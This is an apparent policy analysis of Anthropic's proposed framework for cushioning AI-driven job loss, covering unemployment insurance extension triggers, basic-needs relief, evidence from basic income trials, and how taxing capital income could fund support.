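UI consists of 53 separate programs, run by the states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Federal law sets the broad rules and the states decide most of the details, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*. To qualify, people must have earned enough over a 12-month period and lost their job through no fault of their own. They must also be available for work and looking for it. Most states pay half of a person's previous wage, up to a weekly maximum, for up to 26 weeks. The average benefit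 was $475 a week in the year to February 2026.

The maximum matters most for office workers. Someone who earned $80,000 a year made about $1,540 a week:

| | Mississippi | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Half of weekly pay | $769 | $769 |
| State maximum, July 2025 | $235 | $1,051 |
| Weekly benefit | $235 | $769 |
| Share of old pay | 15% | 50% |
| Total over 26 weeks | $6,110 | About $20,000 |

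Massachusetts can pay unemployment benefits for up to 30 weeks. Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop after 12, according to *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, a July 2026 brief from Equitable Growth, a Washington think tank.

*Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization* (Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, 2019) reports that only 28% of unemployed people drew regular unemployment benefits in 2018. Among people who had not been out of work too long to collect, the share ranged from 10.8% in North Carolina to 63.4% in New Jersey. States generally exclude self-employed people, first-time job seekers and many part-time workers. Others don't apply because they find the rules confusing or the forms too much trouble. Equitable Growth cites a 2022 government finding that almost three-quarters of unemployed people who might have qualified had not applied.

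Anthropic's proposal changes what happens after regular benefits run out, but most unemployed people never receive benefits at all. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese estimate that nearly 2 million more people would have been drawing benefits at the worst point of the Great Recession if every state had matched the average coverage of the ten highest-coverage states. The framework leaves people who never qualified to other programs, although Anthropic's research fund will consider studies of different eligibility rules.

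### When Extended Benefits start and stop

Since 1970 the federal Extended Benefits program has added weeks of unemployment insurance (UI) in states with high unemployment, which it measures in two ways. The total unemployment rate is a three-month average of the state's ordinary unemployment rate. The insured unemployment rate is the number of people claiming regular UI divided by the number in jobs that UI covers, averaged over 13 weeks.

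| Status | Test | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Insured rate ≥ 5%, and ≥ 1.2 × its average in the same weeks of the previous two years | 13 |
| Optional for states | Insured rate ≥ 6% | 13 |
| Optional for states | Total rate ≥ 6.5%, and ≥ 1.1 × the rate in the same period of either of the previous two years | 13 |
| Part of the same option | Total rate ≥ 8%, with the same comparison | 20 instead of 13 |

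The comparisons with earlier years are called look-back tests. They direct help to states where unemployment is rising, but they cut it off where unemployment is high and stays there. Suppose a state has adopted the optional test, and its unemployment rate jumps from 4% to 10% and remains at 10%:

| Year | Unemployment rate | Rate needed for 20 weeks | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 8% | 0 |
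| 2 | 4% | 8% | 0 |
| 3 | 10% | 8% | 20 |
| 4 | 10% | 8% | 20 |
| 5 | 10% | 11% | 0 |

In year 4, the state still passes because 10% is far above the 4% of two years earlier. In year 5, both earlier rates are 10%, so the state would need a rate of 11% to pass. The extension ends even though the labor market is no better. Payments stop for everyone at once, including people partway through their extra weeks, and a new extension cannot start for 13 weeks.

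The insured rate is also flawed because it leaves out people who have used up their regular benefits. If 6% of covered workers are claiming and half of them reach the end of their 26 weeks without finding a job, the rate falls to 3% unless new claimants replace them. Minnesota's extension ended this way during the pandemic. In December 2020, the Labor Department announced that the extension would switch off because the insured rate had fallen, but *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* shows that the share of residents reporting unemployment to the state's UI system was holding fairly steady at the time.

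Both flaws would matter more in a lasting restructuring than in a normal recession. Even the official unemployment rate might fall once people used up their benefits and stopped looking for work, which could end an extension for everyone else.

States also have a financial reason to avoid the optional tests, because they pay half the cost of Extended Benefits through taxes on their employers. Up to 2019, no more than 11 states had used the total unemployment rate test at any one time, except in 2009–13, when the federal government paid the full cost. The federal government paid the full cost again during the pandemic, and 13 states (counting the District of Columbia) adopted the test only until that funding ended. No state has paid Extended Benefits for unemployment since April 2022.

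Congress has filled the gap with temporary programs nine times, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). After the 2008 crisis, people in the worst-hit states could collect benefits for up to 99 weeks. But the emergency programs of 1991 and 2002 started only after the recessions had ended.

### Making extensions automatic

Anthropic cites Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese for its reform. They would have the federal government pay the full cost, remove the look-back tests, and add weeks of benefits when unemployment reaches 9% and 10%. The main competing proposal in Congress is a bill that Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Donald Beyer, both Democrats, introduced in July 2025. It had not passed a year later. The bill would change the insured-rate test, including by counting people on Extended Benefits, according to a summary from Senator Bennet's office (2025).

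| | Current law | Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese | Wyden–Beyer bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for extensions | Federal government and states, half each | Federal government | Federal government |
| State unemployment rates that add weeks | 6.5% and 8%, if the state opts in | 6.5%, 8%, 9% and 10%, if the state opts in | 5.5%, 6.5%, 7.5% and 8.5%, in every state; also a national trigger at 5.5% |
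| Longest total, including 26 regular weeks | 46 weeks | 73 weeks | 78 weeks |
| Look-back tests | Yes | None | None for the insured rate |
| Weekly benefit | Usually half of pay, up to the state's maximum | $50 more during an extension | At least 75% of pay; maximum at least two-thirds of the state's average wage |

The bill is closer to what Anthropic describes than the paper Anthropic cites is. In that paper, Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese consider making the tests mandatory but prefer to give states the money and let them opt in. Most states would probably accept, but the rule would not be uniform across the country.

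Even with a uniform trigger, benefits would vary by state because federal law limits the basic extension to half of a person's regular entitlement. Someone in Florida with 12 regular weeks could get at most six more. The bill addresses this by requiring every state to offer at least 26 regular weeks. Arindrajit Dube's Hamilton Project paper, *A Plan to Reform the Unemployment Insurance System*, goes further by proposing to make UI fully federal, like Social Security.

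Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese estimated the yearly cost of their changes while unemployment was above 6.5%, using simulated recessions:

| Change | Recession like 2008–09 | Much worse recession |
|---|---|---|
| Remove look-back tests | $7.7 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Add weeks at 9% and 10% | $3.1 billion | $18.2 billion |
| Pay $50 more a week | $17.6 billion | $23.7 billion |
| **Total** | **$28.5 billion** | **$52.8 billion** |

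These figures are based on the average benefit in 2018. It has since risen by about a third, so the longer benefits would cost about a third more today.

The extra weeks cost little in the milder case because few people stay unemployed long enough to use them. Even in the much worse recession, UI-eligible workers who have been unemployed for over 46 weeks make up less than 1% of the labor force after 14 months. Their share peaks at 2.4% well over a year later. For the same reason, the economists do not expect longer benefits to do much to stabilize the economy early in a recession. Ordinary claims accounted for about half of the $98 billion rise in yearly UI spending between 2007 and 2009.

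But the simulations assume that the labor market recovers. If it did not, many more people would use every week. An extension from 26 to 73 weeks, at the current average benefit, would cost about $22,300 for each person who used all of it:

47 weeks × $475 ≈ $22,300

Supporting five million such people would cost about $112 billion. The federal government could still afford that, but it would be a different kind of program from the one the economists priced.

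The bill's earlier start also has a drawback, since it would lengthen benefits in healthier labor markets than those in which Congress has usually acted. Yet waiting for Anthropic's Tier 2 figure of about 10% would be much too late for a first extension. Both designs add weeks of benefits well before that point, and they use state rates, so a badly hit state would not have to wait for the rest of the country.

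### Triggers for one industry or occupation

AI could eliminate many of an occupation's jobs without pushing any state over these thresholds. If an occupation of 3 million people lost a fifth of its jobs and none of the workers found new ones, 600,000 people would be out of work, but the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.35 percentage points. Anthropic's research agenda therefore invites studies of automatic extensions "linked to industry or occupation".

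The idea suits AI better than a statewide test does, but it would be hard to administer. The monthly household survey is too small to support it, so officials would have to rely on benefit claims, which miss everyone who does not qualify or apply. The rule could also be unfair, because two neighbors with the same savings and equally poor prospects could receive 26 and 73 weeks of benefits just because one had been a bookkeeper and the other a store manager.

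Trade Adjustment Assistance is a discouraging precedent because it failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for (Equitable Growth, 2026). The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues that nobody knows which jobs AI will affect, so it opposes repeating the program "for coders" and would instead repair unemployment insurance for everyone. That seems the better starting point. Extra weeks of benefits for particular occupations could come later, if claims data showed that people from those occupations were taking unusually long to find work.

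Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would expand support when layoffs spike. Layoff figures respond faster than the unemployment rate, but they would not reflect a slowdown in hiring.

### Whether longer benefits discourage work

People who can collect benefits for longer may search less hard for work or wait for a better-paid job. Employers may then find it harder to fill vacancies and so create fewer. Anthropic says extended benefits did little to discourage job search in the Great Recession and the pandemic.

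A simple comparison of states cannot show whether this is right, because high unemployment itself triggers longer benefits. Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis got around this problem in *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* (2019) by using errors in the early unemployment data. The triggers rely on early estimates of a state's unemployment rate, which statisticians later revise. Sometimes a state got longer benefits only because its early estimate was too high. The researchers could then compare it with a state that had the same revised rate but shorter benefits.

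They found almost no difference in unemployment afterwards. The results rule out a change of more than 0.04 percentage points, up or down, for each extra month of benefits. Benefits were about 17 months longer than usual at the peak of the Great Recession, so the largest effect consistent with the study is around 0.7 points, or about 1.2 million people in today's labor force. The best estimate for that 17-month extension is a 0.17-point fall in unemployment. Most of the mistakes caused short extensions at times when benefits were already long, though the researchers got similar results for more persistent extensions.

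The evidence from the pandemic concerns the size of benefits rather than their duration. Congress added $600 a week to benefits from late March to late July 2020 and $300 a week from late December 2020 to early September 2021, which cost $444 billion in total. Peter Ganong and colleagues (2021), in *Micro and Macro Disincentive Effects of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, used anonymous bank records to measure how quickly people found jobs when the supplements started and stopped. Because everyone received the same supplement, benefits rose by the largest percentage for people whose regular benefits were low. The researchers compared those people with others whose benefits had risen by a smaller percentage.

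They found only a small effect on job finding. Earlier American studies had suggested that a 10% increase in benefits lengthens unemployment by about 5%. The average regular benefit was about $360 a week before the pandemic, so adding $600 raised it by roughly 170%. By the earlier estimates, that would have made unemployment last more than 80% longer. But many people were waiting for their old employer to reopen, and others were avoiding infection or looking after children. The small effect is therefore weak support for Anthropic's claim about longer benefits, and weaker still for people whose old job no longer exists.

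Some studies find larger effects:

- Andrew Johnston and Alexandre Mas studied Missouri, which abruptly cut its maximum duration by 16 weeks in 2011. They compared people who applied just before and just after the change. Each week removed shortened the time people spent out of work by about a quarter of a week.
- Marcus Hagedorn and colleagues compared neighboring counties on either side of state borders. They found that longer benefits raised unemployment, and argued that employers created fewer jobs because workers expected higher pay. Two other teams questioned the method and found much smaller effects in their own border comparisons.

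More typical studies find that 13 extra weeks of benefits keep a person unemployed for about one week longer. If that held for an extension from 26 to 73 weeks, the average person would be out of work for three or four weeks longer, compared with nearly 12 under the Missouri estimate.

These are effects on individuals, and total unemployment may rise by less. When jobs are scarce, a vacancy that one person passes up goes to somebody else. This may be one reason studies of whole states find such small effects. But Johnston and Mas found that unemployment in Missouri fell by about as much as the individual effects implied, even though jobs were scarce.

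The effect of an extension may also depend on how long benefits already last. Acosta, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations*, used five decades of differences between states' Extended Benefits rules. They found that extensions had minimal effects when benefits were already long, as in the Great Recession. That is weak evidence about a first extension beyond 26 weeks, the kind an automatic trigger would produce most often.

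If AI made jobs scarce throughout the economy, the evidence from recessions would be a reasonable guide, at least for the first year or two. It is a poorer guide if AI shrinks some occupations while other employers are hiring, because suitable jobs would be available and a bookkeeper who waited a year for bookkeeping jobs to return would only lose time. An extension for particular occupations would apply in these conditions, so it could affect job search more than the recession studies suggest.

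More time to look for work can also lead to a better job. An Equitable Growth brief points out that after North Carolina cut the amount and duration of its benefits in 2013, people ended up in less suitable jobs and earned less. It also cites research showing that longer benefits improve the match between workers and jobs, especially for women and less-educated workers.

Under current rules, people on Extended Benefits must search for work continually and lose their payments if they refuse any job they are capable of doing. This discourages idleness, but it could also push displaced programmers into the first available warehouse job instead of letting them retrain. Anthropic wants unemployment insurance to serve as a "launchpad" for new careers. To do that, approved training would have to count as a substitute for job search throughout a long extension.

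### Delays, fraud and old computers

A better trigger achieves little if a state cannot pay people on time. During the pandemic, old computer systems failed under the volume of claims, and some states took months to start paying the emergency extensions. Congress chose a flat $600 supplement partly because many states could not quickly calculate a percentage of each person's pay. The Wyden–Beyer bill would replace at least 75% of pay, so states would need systems that can do that calculation.

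With the emergency programs, benefits reached 90% of unemployed workers in California but 25% in Florida, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. More than 20% of Florida's claimants exhausted their benefits in 2020, compared with 6% nationally. The brief attributes the low share of unemployed workers receiving benefits in Florida to the state's short maximum duration of benefits. It recommends federal minimum standards for funding and benefits, more money for administration, and automatic expansion when unemployment rises quickly.

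Fraud also took between $100 billion and $135 billion of pandemic UI benefits, or 11–15% of the total, according to a 2023 estimate by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Improper payments, which include honest mistakes as well as fraud, were a problem before the pandemic too. The Congressional Research Service reports that estimated improper payments have exceeded 10% of UI spending in 14 of the past 18 years.

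Extending benefits is less exposed to fraud than creating a new program, because the state has already checked the claimant's identity and past wages. The pandemic program for self-employed people at first let applicants certify their own eligibility, since no employer had reported their earnings. Any attempt to cover the people UI now excludes would raise the same difficulty in verifying earnings.

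Congress provided $2 billion in 2021 to fix these systems and later halved that amount. The Labor Department awarded states more than $780 million, which paid for identity checks, fraud detection and simpler applications. Nextgov/FCW's *Labor cancels unemployment modernization grants for states* (2025) reports that the department canceled the remaining grants in May 2025. The department confirmed to the Washington Examiner that the cuts totaled roughly $400 million.

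The department said the Biden administration had wasted the money on projects about equitable access. Andrew Stettner, who had run the modernization office, replied that the grants were paying for the kind of fraud prevention the new administration said it wanted. Kaminski (2025) reports that the projects affected included a Kansas program to prevent fraud.

In August 2025, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *ETA Did Not Ensure ARPA Grants Demonstrated Improvements* (2025) examined $219 million in grants meant to improve access to benefits and faulted the department for not making sure they did. By December 2024, states had spent only $2 million of the $204 million in grants for computer systems, according to figures from Stettner in Newsmax (2025). States were still planning and choosing suppliers, which shows that such projects take too long for a government to put off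 until unemployment reaches 10%.

The canceled $400 million is 0.4% of the lowest estimate of pandemic fraud, so the projects would have paid for themselves by preventing that share of similar losses in the next crisis. Congress provided $467 million for 2026 to interview claimants, check their eligibility and help them find work, but that money is not for replacing computers. A Republican bill from March 2026 would make states verify identities and compare claims with national databases, and let the Labor Department withhold 5% of administrative funding from some states that don't comply. Anthropic asks for modern systems that can do these checks in real time, but it does not say how much they would cost or whether the federal government or the states should pay.

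## Supporting people whose unemployment does not end

Unemployment insurance (UI) eventually runs out, even after a long extension. Under the Wyden–Beyer bill, payments would end after 78 weeks, and someone whose occupation has disappeared may be no closer to a job by then. In Tier 2, Anthropic proposes a monthly payment for these people, called basic-needs relief. In Tier 3, it would open that relief to more people and move all benefits toward a common floor. It also names universal basic income (UBI) as a possibility.

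### What happens when benefits run out

Bank records show that households cut their spending sharply when unemployment insurance runs out. Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, followed 182,000 households that received benefits between 2014 and 2016. Their spending on nondurables, such as food and fuel, fell by 6% when the job ended, by less than 1% a month while benefits lasted, and by 12% when benefits ran out. Households then cut back on groceries, drugstore purchases and medical copayments, and their spending was still depressed five months later.

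The households could see six months ahead that their benefits would end, yet on average they did little to prepare. Ganong and Noel's best explanation is that about a third of them spent whatever came in each month. The deadline pushed some people into work, since the monthly rate of finding a job rose from 19% to 26% as benefits ended, but employers were hiring in those years. Ganong and Noel also estimate that longer benefits do four times as much as higher benefits to keep spending steady. If so, relief should start as soon as unemployment insurance ends, because a gap of even a month or two would bring back the drop in spending.

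Other programs replace little of the income that households lose when unemployment insurance (UI) runs out. In *Scraping By* (2017), Jesse Rothstein and Robert Valletta used a government household survey to follow people who exhausted their benefits after the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09. Job loss had cut household income roughly in half, and UI had replaced just under half of the loss. When UI ended, these households lost about a third of their remaining income. Food stamps and other aid replaced only a small part of that, and the share of families in poverty nearly doubled. Food stamps have since become harder to keep. Under a 2025 law, most adults under 65 without children under 14 can receive them for only three months in three years unless they work, train or volunteer for 80 hours a month.

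### Who would get basic-needs relief

Tier 2 of Anthropic's framework would provide relief to two groups: displaced workers who have exhausted unemployment insurance (UI), and people entering the labor market who cannot find a job "after some period of documented search". New entrants get nothing from UI because they have no past wages to insure. Including them makes sense because AI's clearest effect so far is on the hiring of young people. But the relief would start only when unemployment reached about 10%, the level of a severe recession, so graduates who can't find work today would get nothing until then.

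Tier 2 also seems to leave out people who have worked for years without UI coverage. A freelance translator who loses all her clients to AI has no benefits to exhaust and is not a new entrant. She would qualify only in Tier 3, when Anthropic would add the underemployed and people who never qualified for UI.

Anthropic doesn't say how long people must search for work, what counts as searching, or whether they must keep searching once payments begin. A search requirement is usually meant to keep out people who don't want a job. That is harder when software can send 50 applications in an afternoon, and pointless where there are few jobs. Anthropic expects that in Tier 3 some people will eventually stop looking, and a rule that they keep searching would end payments to those with the most reason to give up.

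Paying underemployed people also raises the problem of how quickly to withdraw the relief as they earn more. Suppose the relief is $1,300 a month and someone finds part-time work that pays $1,000. If the government takes away a dollar for each dollar earned, the job adds nothing to that person's income. If it takes away 50 cents per dollar, the person has $1,800, but relief then continues until earnings reach $2,600 a month, which is more than some full-time jobs pay.

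Britain faces a similar choice. A government-backed review by the former minister Alan Milburn proposes a means-tested Youth Allowance with obligations attached. Young people could work part-time before their payments shrank. In an opinion piece for the Basic Income Earth Network, Lee Seng Kiat objects that any means-tested benefit still shrinks as a person's situation improves.

### More money for shortage jobs

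Anthropic proposes higher relief for people who "opt into roles" in healthcare, education, child and elder care, infrastructure, ecosystem restoration or public safety. It is unclear whether they would receive this on top of a wage. If they did, it would work as a wage subsidy, and employers might capture some of it by offering lower wages. A flat bonus would also appeal most to people who had low-paying jobs, because an extra $500 a month is 17% of the old pay of someone who earned $35,000 a year, but 6% for someone who earned $100,000.

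An Austrian experiment suggests that long-term unemployed people may value such jobs for more than the pay. The municipality of Gramatneusiedl guaranteed a job to its long-term unemployed residents, and nearly everyone offered one accepted. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a brief by two economists who helped evaluate the program, reports large gains in social contact, daily structure and sense of purpose. The net public cost was only about €220 per participant per month, partly because the government saved on benefits.

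Residents left short-term unemployment faster than people in comparable places, even though they had to be unemployed for nine months to qualify, which could have encouraged them to wait. This is encouraging for a relief program that starts after a waiting period, though the evidence comes from one small place. The program also created the jobs it offered, whereas Anthropic's bonus could only fill jobs that somebody else was already willing to fund.

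### Two workers after the end of UI

The framework gives no amounts, so any figures have to rest on assumptions. Take two single people with no other income, one who used to earn $100,000 a year and one who earned $35,000. Their state pays half of previous pay, up to $600 a week. Relief and the common floor are both $1,300 a month, close to the federal poverty line for one person. The bonus for a shortage job is $500 and a UBI is $1,000. These are their monthly incomes before tax, with the share of old pay in brackets:

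| Step | Former $100,000 earner | Former $35,000 earner |
|---|---|---|
| In work | $8,333 | $2,917 |
| UI, including any extension | $2,600 (31%) | $1,458 (50%) |
| After UI, under current law | $0, plus any food stamps | $0, plus any food stamps |
| Tier 2: basic-needs relief | $1,300 (16%) | $1,300 (45%) |
| Tier 2: relief with shortage bonus | $1,800, plus any wage | $1,800, plus any wage |
| Tier 3: extended UI, halfway to the floor | $1,950 (23%) | $1,379 (47%) |
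| Tier 3: common floor | $1,300 (16%) | $1,300 (45%) |
| Possible later: UBI in place of relief | $1,000 (12%) | $1,000 (34%) |
| Possible later: UBI on top of relief | $2,300 (28%) | $2,300 (79%) |

Moving from UI to relief costs the lower earner $158 a month and the higher earner $1,300. Replacing the relief with a UBI of $1,000 would leave both worse off, so a government that wanted to switch would have to pay more or keep some targeted help.

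The comparison also depends on the state. In Mississippi, both workers would receive the maximum UI benefit of $235 a week, or about $1,020 a month. Relief of $1,300 a month would pay more, so their income would rise when their UI ran out. To avoid this, a national relief payment would need either a minimum UI benefit that matches it or a top-up for people still on UI.

### The argument over a common floor

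Anthropic argues for the floor on grounds of fairness and cost. UI is based on past wages because it is meant to support people until they find a similar job. After three years without one, a person's old salary is a poor guide to what they need or are likely to earn again, and it is hard to explain why the government should pay one jobless person almost twice as much as another. If 10 million people were on long-term benefits, half of them like each worker in the table, UI at the full rate would cost about $244 billion a year, compared with $156 billion for a $1,300 floor.

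Anthropic also sees the floor as an "on-ramp" to redistribution, since people on a flat payment are already close to having a basic income. This helps if a UBI is coming, but otherwise the higher earner will just have lost half of an already reduced income.

People with mortgages have the most obvious complaint. The former $100,000 earner, with a payment of $1,800 a month, can just about keep the house on UI, but not on the benefit floor. In an ordinary recession, the answer might be that someone out of work for years has to move somewhere cheaper. But if a whole suburb of office workers has to sell at once, prices fall and some people end up owing more than their houses are worth. Reducing benefits gradually would help, and so would letting borrowers pause their payments, as Congress did for federally backed mortgages in 2020. A pause only makes sense, though, if the borrower will eventually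 earn enough to resume payments.

The argument that UI is insurance workers have paid for through their work is good for the first six months and weaker after that. Employers pay the tax that funds regular benefits, probably at the expense of wages. But federal law only requires states to tax the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, and California taxes no more than that, so an employer there pays the same tax for an employee earning $100,000 as for one earning $35,000. Most of the money for long extensions has come from the federal government, so contributions haven't really paid for years of earnings-related benefits.

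Germany made a change like this in 2005. Before then, people who exhausted their unemployment insurance could receive a share of their old net pay indefinitely, subject to a means test. The government replaced that with a flat payment, initially €345 a month in the west, and paid reasonable rent and heating costs separately. The reform set off large protests, partly from people who felt that decades of work no longer counted. Covering housing separately is still worth copying, because housing costs differ most between households and take longest to change.

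The sensible compromise is to keep benefits tied to wages for about the first year and then reduce them gradually. Anthropic's wording allows this but doesn't specify when the reduction would start or how quickly it would happen.

### What the cash trials found

Interest in basic income as a response to AI is growing. *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that German chancellor Friedrich Merz, traditionally cautious about the idea, now thinks it deserves serious consideration. The head of Germany's employment agency expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years, but a similar number could be created. Because new jobs could offset the losses, this forecast supports retraining more than it supports a basic income.

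Two randomized trials provide the most useful evidence on what people do with the money:

| | OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois | Basic income pilot, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1,000 a month for three years | €1,200 a month for three years |
| Started | November 2020 | June 2021 |
| Recipients | 1,000 | 107 |
| Control group | 2,000, who got $50 a month | 1,580 |
| Participants | Aged 21–40, on low or moderate incomes | Aged 21–40, living alone, none unemployed |
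| Effect on having a job | About 4 points lower | None detected |
| Effect on weekly hours | 1–2 fewer | 1.3 fewer |
| Well-being | Better in the first year only | Clearly better, and partly lasting |

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) reports the American results. Recipients' yearly income, excluding the transfer, was about $1,800 lower than the control group's. Their partners also worked less, and the household's other income fell by about 29 cents for every dollar paid out. Recipients mostly used the extra time for leisure. The money did not help them hold out for better jobs, and Vivalt and colleagues can rule out an average wage gain of more than 60 cents. This matters for Anthropic's hope that the safety net can be a "launchpad" into new careers. There were signs that younger recipients got more education, but there was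 no effect on education overall.

*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found the same employment rate among basic income recipients in Germany and the comparison group. The study had only 107 recipients, so the true effect could be up to five percentage points in either direction, and the result does not clearly contradict the American one. About 3% of recipients moved to part-time work. The government lost around €90 a month per recipient in taxes and social contributions, or 7.5% of the payment, though this estimate is also statistically uncertain.

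The trials' results differ more on well-being. German recipients reported better mental health and greater life satisfaction. They also spent nearly 8% of the money on charity or on helping family and friends, according to *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025). Economics for Inclusive Prosperity suggests that the German payments were generous and predictable enough for people to change their lives. The payments raised household income by 46–110%, compared with about 40% in the American trial, but both trials promised three years of payments. The German recipients also lived alone and began in a much more secure position, which may explain as much of the difference.

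Smaller American pilots had better employment results, but they are less reliable. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, collected 30 randomized pilots that reported effects on employment. The average effect was a rise of 0.8 percentage points, and the effects in individual pilots ranged from −19 to +20. Half of the pilots had 151 recipients or fewer, and on average they lost track of 37% of participants. In the four pilots with more than 500 recipients, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points. The best guess for low-income Americans is a modest fall in employment, although the largest of those four pilots, in Los Angeles, lost more than half of its sample.

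Supporters of cash payments now make a narrower claim. The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) argues that money helps most at moments of transition. In one program for young people leaving foster care in New York, homelessness fell from 13% to 1% within a year. Losing a job is also a transition, but the strongest results in the paper are for groups such as young parents and people leaving prison, and a laid-off accountant might respond quite differently.

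Pilot programs in the San Francisco Bay Area, with funding from Google, paid recipients roughly $1,300 a month for a year. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) interviewed a reporter who had followed some of them. One was a community college student with a toddler, whose mother and sister moved in with her within three months of the first payment. Split evenly among the four of them, the payment would be $325 each a month. Other families could afford a dinner out or a birthday party at an amusement park. These are anecdotes, but they show that one person's payment may have to support several people.

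### Why a trial cannot imitate a jobless economy

All of these trials took place in economies where other people were working. US unemployment fell from about 7% to 4% during the OpenResearch trial, so it measured how many people chose to work less when jobs were available. In Tier 3, a recipient who stopped looking for work might leave a job for someone else. The effect on work, which worries critics most, could therefore matter less, while the effects on health, family life and how people spend their days would matter more. The trials are also a poor guide to those effects, because being out of work may feel different when most neighbors are also out of work.

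A few hundred recipients also can't change wages, rents or social norms. Bernhard and colleagues treat the supply of jobs as fixed, which is reasonable for 107 people in a country of over 80 million. They warn that the effects of a larger program are harder to predict. If every adult in a city received $1,000 a month, landlords might raise rents, and employers might have to pay more for unpleasant work. Somebody would also have to pay higher taxes, whereas the people in a trial receive money from outside.

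Permanent payments might also affect work more than temporary ones. Few people would abandon a career for three years of payments, but if the money were permanent, some might train for longer, retire earlier or never start a career. Alaska's dividend is permanent and has not reduced overall employment, but at around $1,000 a year it is far too small to live on.

Anthropic wants its research fund to support longer pilots "at livable levels" that would also measure family stability, children's development and civic participation. The budget limits what these pilots can show. The fund mostly makes grants of $5–30 million, and at $1,300 a month, $30 million would support about 190 people for ten years. Paying every adult in a town with 10,000 adults at that rate for five years would reveal much more about rents and norms, but it would cost $780 million, nearly four times the size of the fund.

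### What a universal payment would cost

The US has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost:

270 million × $12,000 = $3.24 trillion a year

That is around 45% of current federal spending and a tenth of national output. The net transfer would be much smaller, because many people in work would pay the money back through higher taxes, but the government would still have to collect those taxes.

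Relief is far cheaper than the UBI because it goes to fewer people. At 15% unemployment, about 26 million people would be looking for work. Giving each of them $1,300 a month would cost roughly $400 billion a year, an eighth as much as the UBI, and each would receive $300 a month more than the UBI would pay.

The extra money for a UBI would cover people whom a test would miss, such as the freelance translator, the person who has stopped looking for work and the parent who looks after a child. Nobody would lose the UBI by taking a job. UI and basic-needs relief would do almost nothing for people who keep their jobs while their pay collapses, as office workers do in the version of Anthropic's extreme scenario where wages adjust at once, but a UBI would reach them too.

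## Raising revenue when income shifts from wages to capital

Taxes on labor provide about three-quarters of federal tax revenue, according to Brookings. If AI moved income from workers to the owners of capital, that revenue would shrink just as more people needed support. A basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult, for example, would cost more than $3 trillion a year.

If income shifts from wages to capital, the US tax system would capture "a shrinking share of a growing economy" because it taxes labor more heavily than capital. Anthropic makes this argument in the framework, citing a 2025 essay by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. Tax revenue could still rise if the economy grew enough to offset the smaller share.

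### A smaller share of a larger economy

The scenarios for 2030 that Anthropic published in September show how this could work. The table applies illustrative tax rates of 25% on labor income and 10% on capital income:

| In 2030, at 2025 prices | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Labor income | $20.3 trillion | $20.4 trillion | $20.1 trillion |
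| Capital income | $13.8 trillion | $15.9 trillion | $24.3 trillion |
| **Tax revenue** | **$6.4 trillion** | **$6.7 trillion** | **$7.5 trillion** |
| **Revenue as a share of GDP** | **18.9%** | **18.4%** | **16.8%** |

Workers as a group earn almost the same in all three scenarios. The economy is $10.3 trillion larger in the extreme scenario than in the modest one, and owners of capital receive all of the difference. The government collects about $1 trillion more, or about a tenth of the extra output.

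That $1 trillion would be more than enough to pay every unemployed person $1,300 a month. At the extreme scenario's 11.9% unemployment, about 20 million people would be looking for a job, and paying them would cost about $320 billion a year. A UBI would cost three times the $1 trillion.

The government would also have to pay more for nurses and construction workers, because pay outside knowledge work rises sharply in this scenario. Keeping revenue at 18.9% of GDP would take another $950 billion a year, which a 14% tax rate on capital income would raise.

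### How much tax capital really pays

The true tax rate on capital income depends on the kind of income. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) starts with new investments that earn just enough to be worth making. For these, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that the federal government takes about 6% of the return on equipment and 21% of the return on buildings, or very roughly 10% overall.

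The tax rate on equipment is low because companies can deduct its full cost in the first year. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a company that spends $100 on chips saves $21 in tax immediately and later pays 21% of what the chips earn. The government in effect pays for about a fifth of the investment and takes about a fifth of the return, so the tax barely changes whether the chips are worth buying.

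Exceptional profits, and income from assets people already own, bear more tax. The company pays 21%, and Dynan and colleagues assume that shareholders then pay an effective 9% on what is left:

1 − (0.79 × 0.91) ≈ 28%

The estimate assumes that capital income from AI will be split evenly between the two kinds, which gives an average tax rate of 19%, and lowers this to 15% to allow for evasion. For comparison, the average federal tax rate is 20.6% for all households and 25.9% for the richest fifth.

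The next table applies these rates to the extra $10.5 trillion of capital income in Anthropic's extreme scenario and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged.

| Tax rate on the extra capital income | Total revenue | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, if it all comes from ordinary new investment | $7.5 trillion | 16.8% |
| 15%, the estimate of Dynan and colleagues | $8.0 trillion | 18.0% |
| 19%, the same estimate without evasion | $8.4 trillion | 18.9% |
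| 28%, if it all comes from exceptional profits and existing assets | $9.3 trillion | 21.0% |

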